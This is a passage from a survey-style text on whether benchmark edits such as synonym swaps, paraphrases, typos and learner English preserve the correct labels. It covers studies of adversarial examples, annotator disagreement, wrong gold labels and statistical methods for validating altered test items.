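| Reviews | Meaning rating, old rules | Meaning rating, strict rules | Success, old rules (%) | Success, strict rules (%) |
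|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, whole film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp, customer reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

Most of the attack's apparent success depended on loose rules. Strict rules also exclude some good paraphrases, so some of the lost successes may have been valid. Readers would have to judge the excluded rewrites to establish how many were valid. The limit on the similarity of swapped words had the largest effect. Without it, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

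People might do better than a program. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 people to alter 170 film reviews. The writers could only replace single words and were told to preserve meaning and grammar. After each attempt, they saw how the classifier's prediction had changed. They reversed the prediction on 48.8% of the reviews.

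Other readers then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. They judged that only 58% of the writers' rewrites that had reversed the classifier's label kept their original sentiment, compared with 90% of the writers' unsuccessful rewrites and 82% to 93% for four attack programs. The successful rewrites kept their sentiment less often because turning a bad review into a good one is an easy way to reverse the label, and such a rewrite counts as a successful attack even though the classifier is right.

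The writers' low score doesn't show that people are bad at paraphrasing, because the writers weren't allowed to rephrase a whole sentence and were trying to change the classifier's answer. They also needed only about 11 attempts for a successful rewrite that kept the sentiment, while the programs needed hundreds or thousands. A program with that many attempts has a better chance of finding a swap that misleads the classifier but not a reader.

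In one published example, a review kept its label despite a large change of meaning. The reviewer called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". Readers still gave the altered review 1.0, the most negative rating possible, probably because the rest of the review made the verdict clear.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants and over 3,000 texts of up to 50 words. The texts were film and customer reviews, either original or altered by one of nine attacks. Participants first read texts one at a time and judged each as positive or negative. They gave the recorded label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered texts. The paper treats the other 28% of altered texts as having changed class for the reader. But participants also disagreed with the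 labels of 11% of the originals, so the alterations explain only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

Participants later saw originals and altered versions side by side and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes). The average rating was 2.11. Results for five of the attacks follow.

| Attack | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers gave the recorded label (%) |
|---|---|---|
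| BAE | 1.7 | 55.4 |
| BERTAttack | 2.07 | 71.1 |
| PWWS | 2.09 | 74.8 |
| Kuleshov | 2.09 | 86.8 |
| FGA | 2.67 | 84.2 |

BERTAttack, PWWS and Kuleshov had almost the same meaning ratings, but readers chose the recorded label much more often after Kuleshov's changes. A low meaning rating therefore means the label may be wrong, but testers can't use it to decide which items to discard.

Altering more words lowered the meaning ratings but did not clearly affect whether readers gave the recorded label. A single word can reverse a short review, so the label can change even when few words are altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues chose similar numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, so their averages don't describe what the attacks usually produce.

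### Synonym swaps in a test of automated grading

These percentages can't be applied directly to tests of ordinary variation, in which nobody selects the swaps that fool a model. But a bad synonym can change an item's meaning even if a program chose it at random. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the language model Qwen 2.5-72B mark school science answers against a reference answer. They used a software library to add typing errors, scanning errors, extra words, paraphrases and synonyms to the students' answers, but kept the human marks. Synonym swaps reduced the model's agreement with those marks more than any other change.

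The paper describes two answers that the model accepted before the swaps and rejected after them. One question asked what would happen when a switch in a circuit closed, and the reference answer was that the motor would run. The student wrote "The motor will go on", which the program changed to "The alarm will go off". The new answer is wrong, so the model was right to reject it.

The other question was about the hardness of topaz. The student had written, with a double negative, that topaz "cannot get scratched by none of the scratching materials". The swaps turned the last part into "none others them same materials", and a teacher might well give that no mark. The model did reject it, but on the mistaken grounds that the student had named quartz, a word in neither version.

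Deng and colleagues list both cases as false negatives and conclude that the model is sensitive to synonym swaps, though they also suggest that changes in meaning or grammar may be responsible. Two cases can't establish how much of the drop comes from answers that the swaps spoiled. But paraphrasing barely lowered the scores, if at all, which suggests that the problem was the quality of the swaps rather than unfamiliar wording. Until someone checks the altered answers, the drop is weak evidence of a fault in the model.

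### Whether later models paraphrase better

For single questions, the evidence mostly supports the view that these are faults of old tools, and that a recent language model asked for a paraphrase would not turn a motor into an alarm. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three graduate students judged each of 500 rewordings of 100 questions. They were told to accept a rewording only if it kept the question's intent and all its key entities, relations and conditions. The paper reports human consistency rates of 83%, 96% and 98%.

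Even a low error rate produces many bad items in a large test. The 2025 study whose prompt avoids negations requested five rewordings for each of 53,966 benchmark questions. If 2% of these rewordings were faulty, the test would contain about 5,400 bad items. Faulty rewordings may also be hard to identify. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators agreed that language models seldom changed the meaning of a claim, but disagreed about which claims had changed.

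A paraphrase can also be accurate on its own but wrong in context. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice test. For the question "Which two terms are used to describe weather?", a language model reworded the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" as "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". Both annotators objected that the question asks for two terms and the reworded option no longer gives any.

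The evidence on longer texts is less favourable. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had language models edit essays that people wrote in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. In a separate experiment, people wrote essays with a language model's help, and extensive use led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. If the correct answer in a test is the side an essay takes, a rewrite that makes the essay neutral changes that answer.

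Kaliutau planted one error, such as "always" for "often", in each of 80 passages, then had Gemma 4 31B rewrite them. The instructions were to leave the sentence with the error unchanged and reword all the others while keeping every claim and qualification. In a review of 24 rewrites, 20 had a possible change of meaning beyond the planted error.

These were only possible changes, and the task was harder than rewording a bank message because each additional sentence is another chance to make a mistake. If each sentence independently had a 16% chance of changing meaning, over 80% of ten-sentence passages would contain at least one change. Errors as serious as the one in the alarm example are probably rare in paraphrases by recent models. Lost qualifications and weakened opinions are harder to rule out.

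### When a change of meaning matters

Whether such a loss makes an item invalid depends on the question. An example is the news report in which "at least 23" soldiers killed became "about 25".

| Question | Correct answer before | Correct answer after |
|---|---|---|
| What is the report about? | The war in Iraq | The war in Iraq |
| Does the report establish that more than 22 soldiers died? | Yes | No |
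| What minimum number of deaths does it give? | 23 | None |

Each task divides texts into groups that share a correct answer, and a label-preserving change keeps a text within its group. Suppose the answer to a detailed task B always determines the answer to a coarser task A, as a star rating determines whether a review is favourable. Then

O_B(x′) = O_B(x) implies O_A(x′) = O_A(x),

where O_A and O_B give the correct answers for the two tasks. Any change that is harmless for the star rating is also harmless for the verdict, but the reverse is false. Changing "excellent" to "good" may cost a film a star while leaving the review favourable.

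A bank that has checked its rewordings for a classifier with ten broad queues can't assume that they are valid for one with 77 narrow categories. It can safely reuse rewordings checked for the 77 categories with the ten-queue classifier, provided that each category lies entirely within one queue.

A change is also less likely to alter the correct answer if the text repeats the information that determines it. A long film review usually expresses its verdict several times, so readers could still tell that the critic disliked the "neatest" film. A maths problem often gives each number only once. In the student's five-word answer about the circuit, replacing "motor" removed the only word that identified what would run.

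## Labels on which people disagree or which were wrong from the start

Copying a text's label onto a changed version makes sense only if the text had a single right label and was given that label. Some bank messages could fit either "declined card payment" or "card not working" even before anyone edits them, so two careful clerks may label the same message differently. Other texts are simply mislabeled.

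### Disagreement that more labels do not remove

Researchers have studied disagreement most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. The usual labels are entailment (it follows), contradiction (it can't be true if the text is) and neutral (neither). Test makers often ask around five people to label each example, then record the majority answer.

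Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether the minority answers were just noise. They showed 500 pairs of sentences from five datasets to 50 people each, who moved a slider from −50 (definitely not true) to 50 (definitely true). After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings. Noise should scatter the ratings around one value in a bell curve, so they held back ten ratings per pair, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the held-back ratings.

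Most pairs had one cluster of ratings, but in 20% of all pairs a second cluster accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The mixtures generally predicted held-out ratings at least as well as a single curve did, so another group of raters would probably split in much the same way. For one of the divided pairs, the answer depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In a smaller experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski showed people two words, two sentences, or a paragraph and a sentence, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to rate, which may explain part of the rise. Still, a tester who adds an irrelevant sentence to an item can't assume that people will agree as much about the longer version as about the original.

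Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, a dataset they call ChaosNLI. Raters had to pass a test first, and hidden check questions caught those who stopped paying attention. Four of the items, in shortened form:

| Text | Statement | Original five labels | New hundred labels |
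|---|---|---|---|
| A woman on a bench is wearing headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
| A person is gliding with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| Some men go for a drink, and a blonde woman with a fabulous face and figure is sitting at the bar | The men didn't appreciate her figure | 3 contradiction, 2 neutral | 56 contradiction, 44 neutral |
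| Adrin is cocking a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 2 entailment, 3 neutral | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

Five labels had given the wrong impression of the first and last items, on which nearly everyone agrees. More labels confirmed that people are divided on the other two.

The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the items from the SNLI dataset and 32% of those from MNLI. These rates are high because Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five original raters had agreed. The changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full development sets.

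A separate group then gave another 100 labels to each item in samples of 200 items. Although the text had not changed, the two groups' majority labels differed on 6% of the SNLI items and 14% of the MNLI items.

Language models of the time scored about 90% on the items where people agreed most and about 50% where they agreed least. In a paired test, items on which people disagree can therefore produce many flips that have little to do with the edit. Disagreement also affects ratings of free text. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five human judges agreed on only about 25% of the items.

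### Two panels reading the same text

Suppose 55% of all qualified clerks would file a message under category A and 45% under B. A panel of five gives A a majority if at least three of its members choose A:

P(A wins) = Σ C(5, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(5−k), summed over k = 3, 4, 5, ≈ 0.59.

The probability that two panels disagree, with one choosing A and the other B, is 2 × 0.59 × 0.41 ≈ 0.48. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as people agree more.

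| People who choose A | Panel of five chooses A | Two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 48% |
| 70% | 84% | 27% |
| 80% | 94% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 2% |

If one panel labels the original message and another labels a reworded version, a tester may blame the rewording for a difference that would have appeared even if both panels had read the same text. Making the panels larger reduces this problem only slowly. If 55% of people would choose one label and 45% the other, the majority votes of two panels of 101 people would still disagree about 26% of the time.

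The tester can avoid the mistake by comparing the shares of all the labels instead of the winners. Let p and q be the shares in the two panels and m their average. Nie and colleagues measure the difference by the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ).

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical. Suppose 100 clerks split 55 to 45 on the original and another 100 split 48 to 52 on the rewording. The majority has changed, but the distance is only 0.05. In ChaosNLI, two groups of 100 reading identical texts were on average 0.04 apart on questions with two possible answers, so a distance of 0.05 is no reason to blame the rewording. If the second group had split 15 to 85, the distance would be 0.30 and the rewording would be the likely cause. The baseline, here 0.04, must come from groups of the same size as those being compared,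 because smaller groups differ more by chance.

Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten labels. At that rate, using this method on 1,000 messages, with 100 labels for each of the two versions, would cost up to $10,000. With that many labels, the share of annotators choosing A on a single message would still have to change by about 14 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, and with five labels per version, by about 62 points. Averages over many messages can reveal smaller effects, but they don't show which messages the edit affected.

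Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, notes that most benchmarks collect only three to five labels per item. Kohli trained models on samples of the ChaosNLI labels. About ten labels per item gave most of the possible improvement in predicting the share of people who chose each label, but the models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items people disagree on. These results come from training models on one task, so they don't show how many labels a tester needs to detect the effect of an edit.

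*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) uses a design that needs fewer labels for judging paraphrases, collecting up to 15 per item only where the early ones disagree. This will miss some items on which people are divided, because the early raters can agree by chance. If 55% of people favour one of two labels, the first five raters will all choose the same label about 7% of the time.

Language models may help choose the items that need more human labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. But models can't simply replace the human panel, because their errors are correlated, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out. If the errors of any two of 32 judges had a correlation of 0.3, the average of all 32 would be about as precise as that of three independent judges.

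### Noise to remove or information to keep

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises the usual practice of treating disagreement as noise. Plank uses the term "human label variation" for differences that come from real disagreement, subjectivity or several plausible answers.

Some of the disagreement is error, as the older view holds. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels and later judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they reviewed their own labels and to 0.69 after peer review. Part of the rise is automatic, because removing the labels that other annotators reject leaves the ones they accept. But when annotators reject their own earlier labels, those labels were probably mistakes. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*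 (2020) suggests that discussion might settle other disagreements, since raters who had imagined different scenes could describe them to each other and reach a consensus.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, accept that misclicks and misread instructions are errors, but argue that the remaining variation in labels is worth keeping for its own sake because it reflects the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets of preferences between chatbot replies. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

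Which view suits a test depends largely on why annotators disagree about its labels. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) groups the causes into uncertain meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. A bank can remove much of the disagreement about its queues by writing better guidelines, because it defines the categories and can decide where borderline messages go, but nobody has the authority to decide whether swatting is forceful. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical check on whether a task is better described by one shared truth or by a separate truth for each annotator.

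A system may still have to give one answer when people legitimately disagree. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling and records the dissenting opinions. A bank could send each message to one queue but record in its test data how the clerks' choices were split. A tester could then avoid counting a switch between two defensible queues as a plain error.

### How AdvGLUE filtered altered items

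Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, removed items on which annotators disagreed. They built their benchmark, AdvGLUE, by applying 14 kinds of attack to five tasks from GLUE, a collection of language tests. They state in the abstract that around 90% of the altered examples changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but the detailed figures show a different pattern. For the five attacks that change words, the table shows what happened to every 100 alterations that had fooled a model.

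| Task | Removed by programs | Raters divided | Raters chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 77.6 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 80.8 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Inference (RTE) | 77.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 82.1 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 84.7 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Programs removed most of the examples before anyone read them, because the examples either failed to fool two other models or had more than 15% of their words changed. Failing to fool another model doesn't make an example invalid, so the 90% figure can't be used to estimate how many labels were wrong.

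Five trained raters then labelled each remaining item. The researchers kept an item only if at least four raters agreed on a label and that label matched the original. This rule removed between 53% and 71% of the items, and in every task it removed more because raters disagreed than because they agreed on a new label. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites AdvGLUE as evidence that many edits thought to preserve labels do not. The human ratings support this claim for attacks built to fool models.

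The filter would also reject some unaltered texts. Individual raters gave the recorded label to 89% of unaltered film reviews and 80% of unaltered MNLI items. If all items were equally hard and raters answered independently, the four-out-of-five rule would discard about 9% of the reviews and 25% of the MNLI items. The edits evidently caused most of the rejections, but applying the same filter to the originals would have shown exactly how many.

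Rejection rates also depended on the kind of edit. On film reviews, people rejected about 63% of the items they saw from TextFooler, the synonym attack that Morris and colleagues examined, but only about 22% of those from a typo-based attack.

Agreement among raters doesn't guarantee a correct label either. In one published AdvGLUE example, the first question was originally about whether a person can learn mixed martial arts (MMA) at 26 and the second was about learning it at 24, so the gold label was "not equivalent". The attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about the same age, but the benchmark kept the old label and marks "equivalent" as wrong.

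### Gold labels that were wrong before any edit

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) searched 15 benchmarks for errors. They gave each question to several language models and inspected every question for which at least one model's answer differed from the label. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed. The last column shows how much of the models' apparent error disappeared after this cleaning.

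| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Corrected | Errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| SQuAD2.0, HotpotQA and DROP (reading) | 750 | 193 | 16 | 77–91% |
| Three logic sets generated by a program | 600 | 9 | 0 | 0–24% |
| Winograd (what does "it" refer to?) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |

The counts are lower bounds, because the method misses any bad question on which all the models gave the recorded answer. Many of the reading questions had several acceptable answers that the benchmark didn't list. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, and as models improve, bad questions will probably make up a larger share of their remaining errors.

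One SVAMP problem mentions 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The recorded answer is 2, but the right one is 14. Suppose a tester rewords this problem without changing its meaning and keeps the recorded answer. The score then misrepresents whatever the model does:

| Answer to original | Answer to rewording | Scored as | What happened |
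|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | Wrong twice | Right twice |
| 2 | 14 | Failure caused by the edit | The model corrected its mistake |
| 14 | 2 | Improvement | The edit led to a mistake |
| 2 | 2 | Right and stable | Wrong twice |

The second row looks like harmful instability, and the third hides it. Some testers make this problem worse by keeping only the items that a model answered "correctly" in their original form. An item with a wrong label then enters the test only if the model's original answer matched that label, and if the model later answers the changed version correctly, that counts as a failure.

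When a question contradicts itself, a model's answer can flip after a rewording without either answer being right. One GSM8K problem starts with ten stalls of 20 cows each, then divides 40 new cows among "the twenty stalls" and asks how many cows are in eight of them. The answer is 192 if there are ten stalls and 176 if there are twenty stalls and each gets two more cows. A model that switches between these answers may only be interpreting the contradiction differently.

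Bad labels explain only some of the errors models make. Cleaning GSM8K reduced the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about half were real. Vendrow and colleagues warn that developers tend to retire a benchmark once scores reach 90% to 95%, assuming that only label noise remains. Most of the models they tested failed a question about someone who stirred coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", where "it" is the coffee.

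### Labels that depend on the date or the community

Some labels are correct only for a certain time or group of people. Let O_{t,g}(x) be the label that group g would give text x at time t. A change from x to x′ preserves the label if O_{t,g}(x′) = O_{t,g}(x) for the same t and g. If one group labels x and another labels x′, comparing their labels mixes the effect of the edit with the difference between the groups.

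Labels can go out of date, as some medical answers have because of new evidence. Suppose a test from 2024 asks who runs a bank, and the bank has since replaced its chief executive. A model with current knowledge will be marked wrong on both the original question and a paraphrase. If the paraphrase adds "in 2024", the same model may give the old name and be marked right, so the rewording appears to have helped. Including the date in every version of the question keeps the label correct.

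Toxicity labels depend on the raters. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these data were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Raters who were told about a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) found that more conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

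This complicates the usual advice to collect new labels after an edit. If a tester rewrites a harmless post in African American English and has people who don't know the dialect label it, they may call it offensive. The new label would then be worse than the one copied from the original post, and a classifier with the same bias would score well. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend recruiting raters who reflect the population a system will serve and publishing each person's label with information about the raters. A tester can then check whether people who use the dialect labeled the post differently from other raters.

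## Checking that changed items are still valid

A test like *Trans-EnV* has 952,000 rewrites, too many for people to read, so testers ask people to check a sample and use programs to check the rest. The sample can miss the bad items that matter most, and the programs can accept bad items and reject good ones.

### Three questions for the people who check

Testers often check only whether the original and changed texts mean the same thing. This check doesn't show whether a reader could still reach the original answer, or whether a person would ever write the changed text. The first three rows of the table start from the message "The shop declined my card this morning", and the last comes from a school spelling test.

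| Changed text | Is the meaning preserved? | Can the original answer still be reached? | Would a person write this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop declined my card this morning. I was buying a cake for my sister. | No, it adds a fact | Yes | Yes |
| Teh sohp dcelined ym crad tihs mronnig. | Yes | Yes, with effort | Hardly ever |
| My card isn't working. | No | No | Yes |
| "definately", corrected to "definitely" | Yes | No, the mark changes | Yes |

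Whether a changed item is valid depends only on whether its original answer is still correct, so the annotators for *Brittlebench* checked this first. The tester also needs to check whether the meaning is unchanged before blaming a drop in accuracy on wording alone, and whether the text is natural before applying the result to real customers.

A single rating of "quality" would combine problems of meaning with problems of naturalness. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), reviewers corrected machine-written paraphrases in three languages. Nearly all the English corrections fixed the meaning, while every Russian one involved naturalness.

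Even a carefully worded question leaves room for judgement. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for agents in a simulated household. One rewording of "put a book in sidetable" was "is the book in the sidetable yet?" Taken literally, this is only a question, but most people would recognise it as a request.

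### Choosing items and raters

Kim and colleagues wrote 6,554 instructions using 29 types of paraphrase. Suppose raters check 319 of them, 11 of each type, and find 10 that no longer describe the original task.

Those ten are only 3% of the sample, but they could all come from one type of change, which would then be almost useless. A tester should therefore publish the rate for each type as well as the overall rate.

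Small samples can't rule out a troublesome share of invalid items. If raters find no invalid items among n chosen at random, we can be 95% confident that the share in the whole test is below about 3/n. That limit is about 7% for 45 items and 1% for 300. Five invalid items in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true share from 2% to 11%. Many versions of a few originals give less information about this share than the same number of versions of different originals, because if an original is easy to spoil, several of its versions will probably be invalid.

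Raters should answer the changed item before they see the original. A rater who has just read "The shop declined my card this morning" can understand almost any garbled version of it, but the tested model gets only the garbled version. Once the rater has answered, the tester can show both texts and ask about meaning and naturalness.

It also helps to include items that the tester already knows to be valid or invalid. The annotators for *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) received several such questions, including one about a pair that was not a paraphrase, and none made more than one mistake about whether the sense was preserved. A few unedited items are also useful, since raters will reject some of those too.

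For a yes-or-no question about a bank message, two independent raters are usually enough, with a third to settle disagreements. Tasks where people can reasonably disagree need larger panels. If the third rater can't settle a case, the tester can repair the item or drop it, but should keep the original ratings.

### How well the raters agree

Two raters who accept nearly everything will agree often, even if neither reads the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

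κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu and colleagues compared people's choices between two chatbot replies with those of an LLM judge. People chose reply A 39 times, reply B 44 times and a tie 13 times, while the judge chose them 47, 39 and 10 times. The judge agreed with people on 72% of the 96 comparisons and would have agreed on 40% by chance, so κ = (0.72 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.53.

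Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all items are good. Suppose two raters each accept 97 of 100 paraphrases and agree on 96. The agreement expected by chance is 94%, so kappa is only 0.31. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* therefore reports raw agreement and Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that stays high in such cases. For these two raters, AC1 is 0.96.

Kappa can also be misleadingly high if the tester calculates it after throwing out the disputed items. In *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark about memory in conversations, two annotators labelled 200 candidate items without seeing the recorded answers. Their kappa was 0.565 on all 200 items and 0.851 on the 161 that remained after adjudication. The paper explains that only the lower figure measures how reliable the process was.

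Some validation figures measure how often people agree with a program, rather than with each other. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators divided up 1,072 pairs of questions that a program had kept as equivalent, with one annotator judging each pair. They agreed with the program on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. This is good evidence that the program wrongly kept few pairs, but it doesn't show how many it wrongly rejected, or whether another annotator would have made the same judgements.

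### A check of learner English and typing errors

Liu and colleagues applied most of this procedure to the two generators described earlier, *Trans-EnV* for learner English and MulTypo for typing errors. They took ten prompts from each of three benchmarks with fixed answers: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school maths) and HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues). They also took five prompts from each of three benchmarks with open answers: IFEval, where a program checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions, and MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, where an LLM judge assesses the reply.

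The researchers made 360 learner-English variants of these 45 prompts by imitating speakers of eight native languages, and 135 typo variants by using three typo settings. To test both changes together, they took two prompts from each benchmark and combined all eight languages with all three typo settings, which made 288 variants.

Two members of the research team compared each variant with its original and judged whether it kept the meaning and whether it kept the key information needed for the task. A third member settled disagreements. A variant counted as preserved only if it passed both checks. The raters also scored readability and the realism of the typos from 1 to 3, but the paper reports no results for either.

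| Change | Typo setting | Variants | Preserved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner English | None | 360 | 60.0 to 73.3, by native language |
| Typos | 0.1 | 45 | 88.3 |
| Typos | 0.4 | 45 | 76.7 |
| Typos | 0.7 | 45 | 63.3 |
| Both | 0.1 | 96 | 91.7 |
| Both | 0.4 | 96 | 79.2 |
| Both | 0.7 | 96 | 70.8 |

Between a quarter and two fifths of the learner-English variants had lost something the raters considered essential. This fits the error rate of *Trans-EnV*'s own checking model. If one in six of the changes it accepts alters the meaning, and the errors are independent, two changes would alter the meaning of about 30% of prompts.

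Learner English with light typos did better than learner English alone. Adding typos can't restore a lost meaning, so either the 12 prompts in the combined sample were less likely to lose their meaning or the raters judged them more leniently. Liu and colleagues warn against comparing the two samples for this reason. The typo percentages are also rough, because with 45 prompts the margin of error is about 10 to 15 points either way. The decline as typos become more severe is more reliable, because the same prompts appear at every setting.

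The researchers ran the full benchmarks on four models. These are the percentages of maths problems answered correctly, with the learner-English scores averaged over the eight languages:

| Model | Clean | Typos, 0.1 | Typos, 0.7 | Learner English | Both, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 91.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 94.1 | 88.9 | 75.4 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.2 | 85.1 | 68.1 | 65.7 | 47.3 |
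| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 74.2 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 40.8 |

For the open-ended benchmarks, each cell below gives the score on clean text, on learner English and on text with typos at 0.7.

| Model | IFEval (% correct) | MT-Bench (0 to 5) | AlpacaFarm (% preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.4, 64.3, 52.9 | 4.40, 3.93, 4.18 | 92.2, 85.8, 91.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.7, 74.1, 55.5 | 4.11, 3.92, 3.87 | 79.2, 69.8, 71.1 |
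| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7, 50.2, 43.4 | 3.66, 3.37, 3.14 | 44.7, 39.3, 39.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 56.0, 50.2, 37.7 | 3.54, 3.24, 3.07 | 67.9, 58.3, 56.4 |

Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag fell as well, though less on HellaSwag than on MMLU or the maths problems.

Subtracting the spoiled items from these drops would be a mistake, because a text can lose some of its content and still lead to the old answer. At the heaviest typo setting, the raters found that only 63% of variants kept their content, yet GPT-5.2 still solved 91% of the maths problems. Maths problems may survive typos better than the other prompts do, because MulTypo doesn't change numbers. GPT-5.2 may also have been trained on problems from GSM8K, which is public. In either case, raters should judge separately whether someone could still reach the old answer.

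The opposite problem is likely on IFEval. Suppose a prompt asks for a reply containing the word "mountain", and a typo changes this to "fountain". A model that follows the changed instruction gets no credit, because the scoring program still checks for "mountain".

Spoiled items also affect the comparison that most interested Liu and colleagues, between the combined drop and the sum of the two separate drops. On the maths problems, the two were about equal on average. On MMLU, Llama's combined drop was about 11 points smaller than the sum. The model may handle two difficulties at once relatively well, but the gap could also arise because typos can't spoil an item that learner English has already spoiled. The researchers suggest repeating the analysis on prompts whose task is still intact after the changes.

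### Similarity scores and entailment tests

The cheapest automatic check measures the angle between the two texts' embeddings, a and b, which are lists of numbers like those from SimCSE:

similarity = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject tend to score high, even when they differ in a detail that decides the answer.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both similarity scores and human ratings for reworded instructions to LLM judges. Claude 3 Opus wrote four rewordings of the instructions, and the average similarity between versions was 0.93, well above the common threshold of 0.80. Three annotators rated whether pairs of instructions required the same task. Their average rating was 76 out of 100, equivalent to about 4 on a five-point scale, which the paper treats as high equivalence. The two scales aren't comparable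 point by point, but a pair can evidently score well above the threshold while readers still have some doubt that both versions require the same task.

An entailment test uses a model trained for natural language inference. As before, M(x) is the set of situations in which x is true, so x′ entails x when M(x′) lies inside M(x). A one-way test checks only that x′ entails x, so it accepts a change from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A two-way test also checks that x entails x′, so it rejects this change if the model detects the difference.

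Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied a one-way test of implication to rewordings, typing errors and added context in school maths problems. A one-way test suits added context, because the longer text should imply the shorter one but not the reverse, but it can miss additions that change the answer. For example, if a problem asks how many eggs Ana has after buying six, and the added sentence is "She drops two on the way home," the new text still implies that Ana bought six eggs, but the answer changes from 6 to 4.

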